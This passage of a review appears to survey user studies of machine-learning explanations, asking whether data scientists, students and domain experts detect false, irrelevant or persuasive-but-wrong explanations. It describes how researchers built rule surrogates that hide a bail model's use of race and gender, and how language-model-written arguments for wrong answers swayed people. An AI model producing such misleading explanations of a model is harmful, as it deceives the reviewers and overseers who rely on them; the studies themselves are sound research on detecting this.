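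Even participants who saw normal charts were too willing to deploy the model, given that the data still contained the false ages. Across all groups, 18.3% rated the model as not ready and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds thought it was ready. Many relied on their experience with similar performance figures. Others made up a story to fit the chart. One participant who saw manipulated SHAP charts listed a college education, full-time private-sector work, marriage and white race as signs of a high income, and said this "makes actual sense".

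### Reading skill and experience

The survey's accuracy questions tested only whether people could read the charts. One asked for the third most important input "according to the explanation system", so a participant who correctly read a false chart was marked correct. Manipulation could therefore leave accuracy unchanged, and a high score was not evidence that a participant understood the model.

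GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, and were more sceptical of the model when shown false charts. But Kaur and colleagues could not feasibly run SHAP on the GAM, so the two groups saw different models, different kinds of explanation and different chart designs. The GAM users may have done better because their charts were clearer, not because a GAM's charts are faithful by construction.

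Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score on the charts of single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two types of chart. About half showed no understanding, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers in the data.

Experience helped somewhat. In exploratory analyses, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and rated the model as less ready to deploy. They also had less confidence in the explanations and the model, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), with experience accounting for only about 3% and 7% of the variation. However, one participant with four years' experience saw no red flags in the manipulated GAM charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

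### Whether interactive tools make people more careful

If data scientists accept charts too quickly, tools that make them explore the model might help. Kaur led a second team that tested this idea in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024). They started from the theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited time and information settle for an answer that seems good enough. They expected static charts to encourage this and interactive tools to discourage it.

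They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five set-ups, again with the census data and the false ages. Two groups had static charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Two more had interactive dashboards, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users filter the data, edit a person's details and see how the prediction changes. The control group had an ordinary notebook without ready-made explanation charts. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and model, such as which input they would remove and which change would raise a person's predicted income.

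| | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | **59%** | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Minutes spent | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

People with interactive dashboards were no more accurate than those with static charts and spent no longer on the questions, but they found the work harder and needed more than twice as many hints. Some complained that the dashboards were burdensome or took too many clicks. A dashboard that lets users edit an input and rerun the model offers the check that was missing from the 2020 survey, but having it available did not lead to better answers.

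All four groups with explanation tools scored close to 40%, which is what random guessing would have produced, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. Chance also weakens the evidence for bounded rationality. Kaur and colleagues emphasise that people with tools chose merely plausible options for 60% of their answers, but three of the five options were in that category, so random choice would have produced the same figure. The short times and the participants' comments about relying on common sense support the theory better than the counts do.

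The experiment also does not show that people do better without explanations, because the control group had the means to produce them. It received code for calculating the overall importance of each input, a link to software that explains single predictions, and hints, one of which included an explanation chart. Apart from that one, participants had no finished charts, so they had to read documentation and write code. The study therefore suggests that working out an explanation teaches people more than receiving one, although the control group also had a different model and spent four to six times as long on the questions.

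Previous experience did not stop people from settling for plausible answers, though it made them slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a glance at the chart suggested. More accurate participants were less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25). In the 2020 survey, by contrast, confidence in understanding the charts rose with accuracy (0.49). The most likely reason for the difference is that the earlier questions tested whether participants read the charts correctly, while the later ones tested whether they were right about the data and model. Part of the negative correlation may also come from the control group, which was more accurate and more cautious.

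### Choosing between conflicting explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain a single prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

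Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into scores. Suppose one explanation of an applicant's risk estimate lists debt, credit history and income, in that order, and another lists debt, income and credit history. The top three inputs are the same, so *feature agreement* is 1. Only debt has the same position in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 1/3. If one explanation shows income raising the estimate and the other shows it lowering the estimate, but the signs of the other two inputs match, *sign agreement* is 2/3.

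They applied six explanation methods to a neural network trained to reproduce the risk scores of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, some defendants' explanations ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally greater on a credit dataset with more inputs. Disagreement doesn't always mean that one explanation is wrong, since some methods measure different things. For example, one method measures the gradient, while another, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the input's value.

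The researchers then showed conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement that involved KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, they chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient times input only 7% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

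- 33% preferred a method for its theory, its stability or how recently it was published.
- 32% thought that one explanation matched their intuition better.
- 23% considered LIME and SHAP the right methods for data in tables.

The theory behind a method is at least relevant to faithfulness, but none of these reasons involves checking what this particular network does. Checking whether an explanation matches intuition tests only its plausibility, so it could lead people to reject a correct description of a biased model. One participant did notice that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive inputs such as age and race, and thought this might mean the data was biased.

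Participants had no access to the network, so they could hardly have tested it, but their accounts of their own work were similar. Fourteen had met such disagreements in practice. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement, and five had no clear way of deciding. Only two suggested using a fidelity score. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 people. Fidelity scores would not always have settled these disagreements, since the scores can conflict too. The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that practitioners still use fidelity scores less often than expert knowledge.

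*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, and lets the developer control how much they agree. This would spare data scientists from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because two methods that share a flaw can produce the same false explanation.

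### Recognising a faulty model from its explanations

The manipulated charts in the 2020 survey were false explanations of a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) instead tested whether people can use real explanations to recognise a faulty model. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience of machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap explaining the prediction, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell.

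One model was normal. Three conditions produced obvious errors: a model trained on random labels, a model whose final layer the researchers had reset, and a normal model given breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected the models in these conditions, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely cited the heatmaps.

The most informative condition was a model trained on photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so a model could name the breeds correctly without recognising a dog, and only the heatmaps could give it away. (In a separate test with a classifier of birds and dogs, the researchers confirmed that heatmaps do highlight the background when a model relies on it.)

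| Heatmap method | Normal model: average rating | Model trained with fixed backgrounds: average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify faulty models from the explanations. This is clearly right for integrated gradients, since participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one. It seems too pessimistic for the other two methods, where ratings fell by more than a point and a half even though participants could not tell from the breeds that anything was wrong. Most participants also noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they lacked the confidence to act on it, and some still recommended the model.

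The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show how much of the fall they caused. The odd backgrounds may have aroused suspicion on their own. It is also unclear whether people would rely so heavily on the model's answers in a task where they could not check them. Anyone can learn to recognise a beagle, but a data scientist without lending experience can't tell from an application that the risk estimate is wrong.

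### What satisfaction with an explanation shows

Participants in all these studies had a chance to notice something wrong or conflicting, but many evaluations of new tools include nothing of the kind. In *FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024), for example, 15 master's students in data science tried a new chart for explaining credit risk predictions. Twelve said they knew little about the dataset, so they resemble non-expert data scientists more closely than most participants in such research do.

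The FIPER chart combines two explanations of the same prediction. One is a rule from a method called LORE, such as "if the applicant is under 33 and has been employed for less than a year, the risk is bad". The other is a set of SHAP values, which determine the order of the inputs. The students compared the chart with the rule as raw text and with an existing graphical version. For three applicants, they named the inputs in the rule, the conditions that did not matter to the prediction, and the condition that mattered most.

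The 15 students made fewer errors with FIPER, though they took longer. Ten preferred it, 13 considered it the most valuable, and ten found it more understandable. This is good evidence that the chart is easier to read than a line of code-like text, at least for students like these. Some of the advantage probably came from the extra information in FIPER, which displays the importance of each input, while the other two versions show only the rule.

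Cappuccio and colleagues set out to test whether the displays help data scientists understand the model, but they scored the students' answers about the explanation and never compared the rule with the model's behaviour. The ratings therefore do not show that the students understood the model. If the software had attached a rule from a different model, the students could have made just as few errors and been just as satisfied.

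In an example from their paper, Cappuccio and colleagues describe the rule for one loan applicant as referring to length of employment, the purpose of the loan and age. SHAP gave the most weight to two other inputs, the applicant's checking account and housing. The raw text of the rule does contain conditions on both, including that the applicant does not own a home, but the chart appears to leave out such negative conditions. A student could therefore read the chart correctly and prefer it to the alternatives without knowing the full rule or whether the model follows it.

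## Experiments that show people false or empty explanations

Researchers can test whether people notice when an explanation does not describe the model. They give everyone the same model and predictions, randomly assign people to different explanations, and compare the groups' trust or performance. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the explanations. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because people may have believed a false explanation or ignored all the explanations.

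An explanation can fail in three ways, and these experiments differ in which one they test. It can be false, like a chart that credits income when a bank's loan model relies on postcode. It can be correct but irrelevant to how the model reached its estimate, like a display of the model's overall accuracy beside a comparison of the applicant's debts with other people's. Or it can be a persuasive case for a wrong answer, like a written argument that a reliable applicant will default. Only the first failure makes an explanation unfaithful to the model. A case for a wrong answer can even be faithful, if it gives the model's real reasons for its mistake.

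### Heatmaps from the wrong model

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online crowd workers, in groups of about 83, to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw a neural network's guess, and the network was the same for everyone.

One group saw heatmaps that integrated gradients produced from that network. These mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Another group saw heatmaps from a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so these heatmaps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

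| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error (years) | Rating of the explanation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| The network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| The guess and the network's own heatmap | **8.0** | **5.37** |
| The guess and another network's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The guess and random blobs | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The network's guess helped, but none of the heatmaps significantly changed accuracy or trust compared with the guess alone. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. Another group saw no heatmaps but read that the network's guesses came from a fallible teammate called Pat. That group's average error was also 8.0 years.

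Some participants noticed that the heatmaps were wrong and followed the network anyway. One wrote that it did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That is sensible when people can judge the answer by looking at the face, but it means we can learn little from the result about cases where readers have only the explanation.

The experiment rules out large effects more convincingly than moderate ones. The confidence intervals are consistent with the network's own heatmaps bringing people's guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the network's, and with the random blobs pushing them up to 1.48 years further away. An effect of either size would be 30–40% of the typical gap between people's guesses and the network's. The researchers designed the study to detect one-year differences in accuracy, and the groups with real and random heatmaps differed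 by 0.7 years.

It is also uncertain how faithful the network's own heatmaps were. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, integrated gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. Chu and colleagues also displayed only the size of each pixel's contribution, not its sign, and the sign was what changed most visibly when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network. The first two kinds of heatmap may therefore have differed less in faithfulness than the researchers intended, though the random blobs were certainly false.

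### Rules that leave out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found a far larger effect in a study where participants had almost nothing but the explanation to judge by. They recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. From 37 facts about defendants, the students first chose which ones a model should and should not use to predict whether someone released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

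The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. The model was a short list of if-then rules, so one group of students could read exactly how it worked.

For the other groups, software built new lists of rules by searching a large set of candidate rules for a combination that was easy to read and usually gave the same output as the model. To produce misleading explanations, the researchers removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender and gave lists a higher score for including the facts that the students wanted. In the main experiment, 41 students each saw one list and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

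| Rules that students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | **88%** |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. If those figures stand for one student in 11 and eight in nine, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

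Students' trust depended on whether the rules mentioned race and gender, not on whether the rules were faithful. The imitation that included race, gender, previous jail time and missed court dates was also unfaithful, because the model did not use the last two. Students who saw this imitation rejected the model about as often as those who saw the real rules.

An imitation that doesn't use race or gender can still match 98% of the model's outputs, because other facts about a defendant partly reveal both. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. Their example works like the savings surrogate, except that the forbidden input and its stand-in always have the same value.

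They also prove a more general result. There is always an explanation without the forbidden inputs whose rate of disagreement with the model is at most

e + 2r + a

Here e is how often the best explanation that may use any input disagrees with the original model, and r is how often the best model without the forbidden inputs disagrees with the original model. The extra disagreement from explaining this second model without the forbidden inputs is a. If e is 1%, r is 2% and a is 1%, the limit is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6%. Anyone who accepts explanations that match the model 94% of the time could then approve one that hides the model's use of race.

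Six of the law students used an interactive version of the software instead of taking part in the main experiment. They could ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result makes sense, because when students asked such questions, the software showed them rules that mentioned race or gender.

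The students already knew to ask about race, but bias is harder to spot when a model uses a proxy for race, such as postcode. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people who generally trusted AI more noticed direct bias as well as others did, but were less likely to notice proxy bias.

### Accurate details with no bearing on the decision

A display can also mislead people without containing any false statements. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict who will pass the bar exam, the qualifying exam for US lawyers. It predicts that all Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it predicted that everyone would pass, which would be right 94.8% of the time.

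The researchers divided 83 crowd workers into three groups. Everyone saw the profiles of eight candidates, the model's predictions, and some background, including the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the system. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw figures for the model's accuracy. The third saw the accuracy figures along with charts comparing each candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates. None of the displays revealed that the model used only race and gender.

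Participants with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those with the plainest display. The middle group's score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either.

The evidence that the extra detail hid the model's bias is weaker. Of the 28 people with the plainest display, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in the other groups. People with the plainest display also rated the model significantly less fair between races, giving it 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, while each of the other groups gave it 4.8. But ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

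Correll and colleagues tested irrelevant information, but their display also encouraged false beliefs about the model. They showed every input to suggest that the model used them all. For the similar candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to notice that the model predicted that every Black man would fail. A participant who concluded that grades mattered therefore drew a false conclusion from true statements. A bank could easily give the same impression by accident if it listed an applicant's income, debts and savings next to a decision. A fidelity score could not detect this, because a list of facts about the applicant contains no claim about the model to check.

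Some kinds of empty explanation are much more persuasive than others. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 people to choose a driving route on a map that showed how long each route would take. Software then recommended a route, typically a longer one, without giving a genuine reason, and participants chose again. Two explanations changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. One was a long, truthful passage about general matters such as topography and traffic signals. The other compared the recommended route only with worse ones. An explanation full of formulas changed choices 15% of the time, and one that flattered the driver did so 18% of the time.

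A version with no explicit explanation changed only 10.7% of choices, but it also put the routes in a table ranked by speed, which made it easier to see that the recommendation was poor. So this version does not show how people would have responded to the original display without an explanation, though the four explanations can still be fairly compared with one another.

Relevant information may instead reduce trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts of biased models. People who understood the charts better perceived more bias, and those who perceived more bias trusted the model less. These are correlations, so they do not prove that understanding the charts lowered trust. Participants also trusted a model more if they believed it would give them a loan.

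### Written arguments for wrong answers

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, even when the reason played no part in producing the answer. Most experiments with such explanations test whether they persuade people to accept wrong answers.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and could change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons generated by GPT-3, an older language model, when the researchers had it complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because".

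A wrong verdict without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total in both cases. For false headlines, reasons that would not have supported the verdict even if true were 0.35 points less persuasive than logically valid ones.

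Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can lower their rating much further than they can raise it. The analysis treats every rating as independent, although each person gave 20, so its p-values are probably too low.

This experiment tested persuasive arguments for wrong answers, not false accounts of a model. GPT-3 argued for whichever verdict on the headlines the researchers had chosen, so there was no decision process that its arguments could describe correctly or incorrectly.

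Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used real answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

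The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the working that the model writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3. For one group, these argued that the answer was right, and for the other, they argued both sides.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
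|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | **75.0%** | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | **83.0%** |
| Arguments for both sides | 67.7% | **46.9%** | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces or one-sided arguments accepted more of the right answers. But traces left the acceptance rate for wrong answers unchanged, and one-sided arguments raised it by less than four percentage points. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether they were right or wrong, while arguments for both sides helped people tell the difference.

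The benefit of seeing both sides is also uncertain. Seeing both reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in three. The researchers published no significance tests for these comparisons. What they call false trust, the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% for everyone else.

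*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* provides better support for two-sided explanations. In its experiment, 80 crowd workers checked factual claims. They relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong, but less so when they saw arguments for both sides. Those who saw both sides still did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to faithfulness. V3 received only the question and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer. Yet participants found V3's one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace. Reasoning traces are not necessarily faithful either, as Palod and colleagues stress, but they at least come from the model being explained. An explanation can evidently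 give people a strong sense of insight into a model even if it was written without any information about how the model works.

Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not find it helpful. They may have trusted an answer because the trace seemed helpful, or called the trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

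Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, asked eight participants to rate the faithfulness of explanations of hate-speech classifications. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the study's measure of faithfulness. This is weak evidence, partly because there were so few participants. The measure also compared explanations with words that human annotators had marked as important, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

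### False reasons for right answers

An AI can also give false reasons for a right answer. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), the AI's advice was always correct and only the reasons varied. The 160 participants, 40 in each group, classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They did six alone, then 12 with or without help from the language model GPT-4o, then six more alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words.

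| Help during the main task | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Name of the style | 87.9% | 65.4% | **62.4%** |
| Name and correct reasons | **92.5%** | **72.5%** | 60.0% |
| Name and false reasons | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People shown false reasons were significantly less accurate in the main task than people shown correct ones. The advice was always right, so the false reasons must have led some of them to reject it.

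The results do not establish Spitzer and colleagues' further conclusion that false reasons harm people's ability to do the task alone later. In the final test, the group with false reasons scored nine points lower than the group with correct ones, or about half a photograph out of six, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The group with false reasons scored only two points lower than people who had seen just the name of the style, and it had improved by 11 points since the first test. The evidence is slightly stronger for the written descriptions, where people with false reasons did significantly worse than those who saw only the name, though not significantly worse than those with correct reasons.

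The false reasons were wrong about architecture because they attributed features of one style to another. The researchers did not check which features of a photograph had led GPT-4o to its answer, so even the correct reasons could have been unfaithful to the model. The experiment is relevant to a data scientist who hopes to learn about lending from a model's explanations, but it does not test whether anyone can recognise an unfaithful explanation.

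### Whether data scientists would do better

None of these experiments set out to recruit data scientists. Training in data analysis would probably help people most in recognizing irrelevant statistics. Someone who builds classifiers should want to know what share of candidates pass the bar exam before judging whether 93.7% accuracy is impressive. Even so, familiar performance figures reassured many of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey.

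Training would help less when people are misled because they don't know the subject. Palod and colleagues chose participants who could follow an explanation but not check the answer. A data scientist with no experience of lending is in much the same position when reading an argument that an applicant will default. Feeling well informed may not protect people either. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02).

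Unlike the law students in the main bail experiment, data scientists can usually change an input and run the model again. Changing only a defendant's race would quickly expose the misleading rules. A fidelity score would not reveal the problem, since a 98.2% match would look reassuring. But data scientists have to think of changing the input, and practitioners with interactive dashboards did no better than those with static charts.

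The law students approved a discriminatory model because its explanation looked acceptable, but the data scientists who saw Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts attributed the charts' faults to the model.

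## How knowledge of the domain changes what people accept

Both groups compared the explanations with what they already believed about defendants or incomes. Domain experts have more knowledge to draw on in this comparison, which could make them harder or easier to mislead.

### Two predictions about experts

Experts' knowledge of a subject may help them catch false explanations, but it may also lead them to accept false explanations that agree with what they know. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, argues that a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that impresses a layperson with its technical terms, but also that people may be more likely to accept explanations that match their beliefs.

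Both views predict that a loan officer will reject an unfaithful chart that looks wrong, such as one that attributes a refusal to the weekday of the application. Their predictions differ for unfaithful charts that look plausible, such as the one that attributes the decision to income when the model relied on postcode, so only an experiment with explanations of that kind can distinguish them.

Some of the evidence in favour of experts comes from explanations with visible mistakes. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people identified birds with help from an AI that sometimes gave deliberately incorrect explanations. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, these explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. But the incorrect explanations did not match the birds in the pictures, so anyone who knew birds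 could see the problem.

People also notice a model's errors more easily in a subject they know. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 native English speakers whether a neural network had classified handwritten digits correctly. Each digit came with three similar images from the training data as an explanation. Half of the 42 digits were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were from Kannada, an Indian script. Participants were slower with the Kannada digits and had more difficulty telling right classifications from wrong ones. Everyone judged both scripts, so differences between participants can't explain the gap. The study did not test whether the three images explained the network's answers faithfully.

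### Doctors, students and butterflies

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied faithfulness and plausibility separately. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors and gave them three tasks, each with two categories of image:

- **Male and female monarch butterflies.** The researchers taught the students that males have black spots and thin veins on their hindwings. They did not teach the doctors.
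- **Monarch and viceroy butterflies.** They taught both groups that viceroys have horizontal lines on their hindwings.
- **Two lung conditions in chest X-rays.** They taught neither group, since the doctors already knew the difference between pneumonia in one lobe and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax).

In each task, participants classified four images themselves. For each image, they then saw an explanation of a model's prediction and rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told them that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

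Han and colleagues drew heatmaps by hand for models that did not exist. Each heatmap highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. Beside it they printed an "F-score", a fidelity score between 0 and 1 that stands for the share of slightly altered images on which a simple surrogate gives the same or nearly the same output as the model. They set the score either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05), and explained to participants how to read it.

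The table shows how much each property changed the average answer. Bold marks differences that were significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Task and group | Plausible minus implausible, high F-score | Plausible minus implausible, low F-score | High minus low F-score, plausible heatmap | High minus low F-score, implausible heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sexes, doctors (untaught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** |
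| Butterfly sexes, students (taught) | **1.50** | **1.05** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Butterfly species, one taught group | **1.63** | **1.47** | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Butterfly species, the other taught group | **1.25** | **0.95** | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| X-rays, students | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, doctors | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Among people who knew the subject, plausibility had a significant effect in all eight comparisons and faithfulness in none. Plausibility had no significant effect on people who did not know the subject. Doctors showed the first pattern with X-rays and the second with monarch wings, so the difference comes from knowledge of the subject and not from being a doctor. Even students who had just learned one rule about spots and veins responded much as the doctors did to X-rays. A data scientist who has read a little about lending may therefore judge explanations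 partly by plausibility.

Part of this effect is reasonable, because participants were judging the model, not the explanation. If a heatmap has an F-score of 0.95 and highlights an irrelevant corner of the X-ray, the model probably does rely on that corner, and a doctor is right to reject the model. But a heatmap with an F-score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so where it points should make little difference to the rating. The doctors' mistake was to rate the model 1.11 points higher when a low-scoring heatmap pointed to the right part of the lung. This is the best evidence for the view that experts accept false explanations that agree with what they know.

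The doctors may also have mistrusted an unfamiliar number. One wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats". If so, the result is still relevant, because a hospital that printed fidelity scores beside its heatmaps would have the same problem.

The paper contains some errors, though they probably don't affect this conclusion. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but they print the result as 0.0001. The results they mark as significant fit the correct threshold, but four of the nine in the table have p-values between 0.0002 and 0.0008 and would fail the printed one. The test statistics for the doctors' two significant X-ray results are also the same as those for one of the butterfly groups, although the averages differ, so one pair may be a copying error.

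### Whether laypeople follow faithfulness

Han and colleagues have much weaker evidence for their other main claim, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. The F-score had a significant effect on laypeople in only one of four comparisons, in which doctors, as the laypeople, judged models that identify the sex of butterflies from implausible heatmaps. On the X-rays, where the difference in knowledge was natural, the students' answers changed by only 0.32 and 0.09 points, and neither change was significant.

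The 22 students may have been too few to detect a modest effect. The change of 0.32 in their ratings has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.8. But the doctors, who supposedly ignored faithfulness, responded more strongly than the students in the same comparison. When the heatmap was plausible, a high F-score raised the doctors' ratings by 0.82 points, although the p-value of 0.0026 was slightly above the corrected significance threshold.

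It is also unclear who counted as a layperson. The paper reports keeping only people who misclassified all four images. Someone guessing would do that only one time in 16, yet the published averages fit groups of 20 doctors and 22 students. The researchers more likely removed those who classified all four correctly.

Even a strong effect would not have shown that laypeople can recognise a faithful explanation, because the researchers gave participants a score for the heatmaps' faithfulness and taught them what it meant. Few real users get either. The scores were also extreme, and nobody had to interpret a score of 0.6 or choose between conflicting scores. A real F-score measures matching outputs, so it could be high for an explanation as misleading as the savings surrogate.

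Han and colleagues write that laypeople "correctly focus" on faithfulness. That is right as a first step, but faithfulness is of little use to a student who can't read an X-ray. A high F-score beside the heatmap means that the model relies on the highlighted area, but the student still doesn't know whether it should. A low score means only that the heatmap is poor. The students' nearly constant answers on the X-rays were therefore reasonable. One said they relied on the F-score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

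### What implausible explanations do to trust

Everyone in Han and colleagues' study saw explanations, so the study can't show whether plausible ones raised experts' trust or implausible ones lowered it. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) included a group that saw no explanations. It used photographs of cats and dogs, so every participant could count as an expert.

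Sixty university students each reviewed 40 photographs labelled by a simulated classifier that was right either 70% or 95% of the time. One third saw only the labels. Another third also saw boxes around features such as eyes, ears and paws, and the rest saw boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers drew the boxes themselves and tested them on 14 people, revising or dropping any that fewer than 80% rated as intended.

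The students then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the classifier would label each one correctly. Students who had seen the implausible boxes expected significantly more errors than either of the other groups, even though all three groups had seen the classifier make the same number. The type of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in how far the students' expected accuracy was from the true accuracy. When students estimated the accuracy as a percentage, those who had seen implausible boxes again gave lower figures than those who had seen no boxes, but the effect was smaller.

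In this study, students who saw plausible boxes did not expect more of the classifier than students who saw no boxes, but boxes that looked wrong lowered students' trust in it. Each combination of boxes and accuracy had only about ten students, so a small benefit from plausible boxes could have gone unnoticed.

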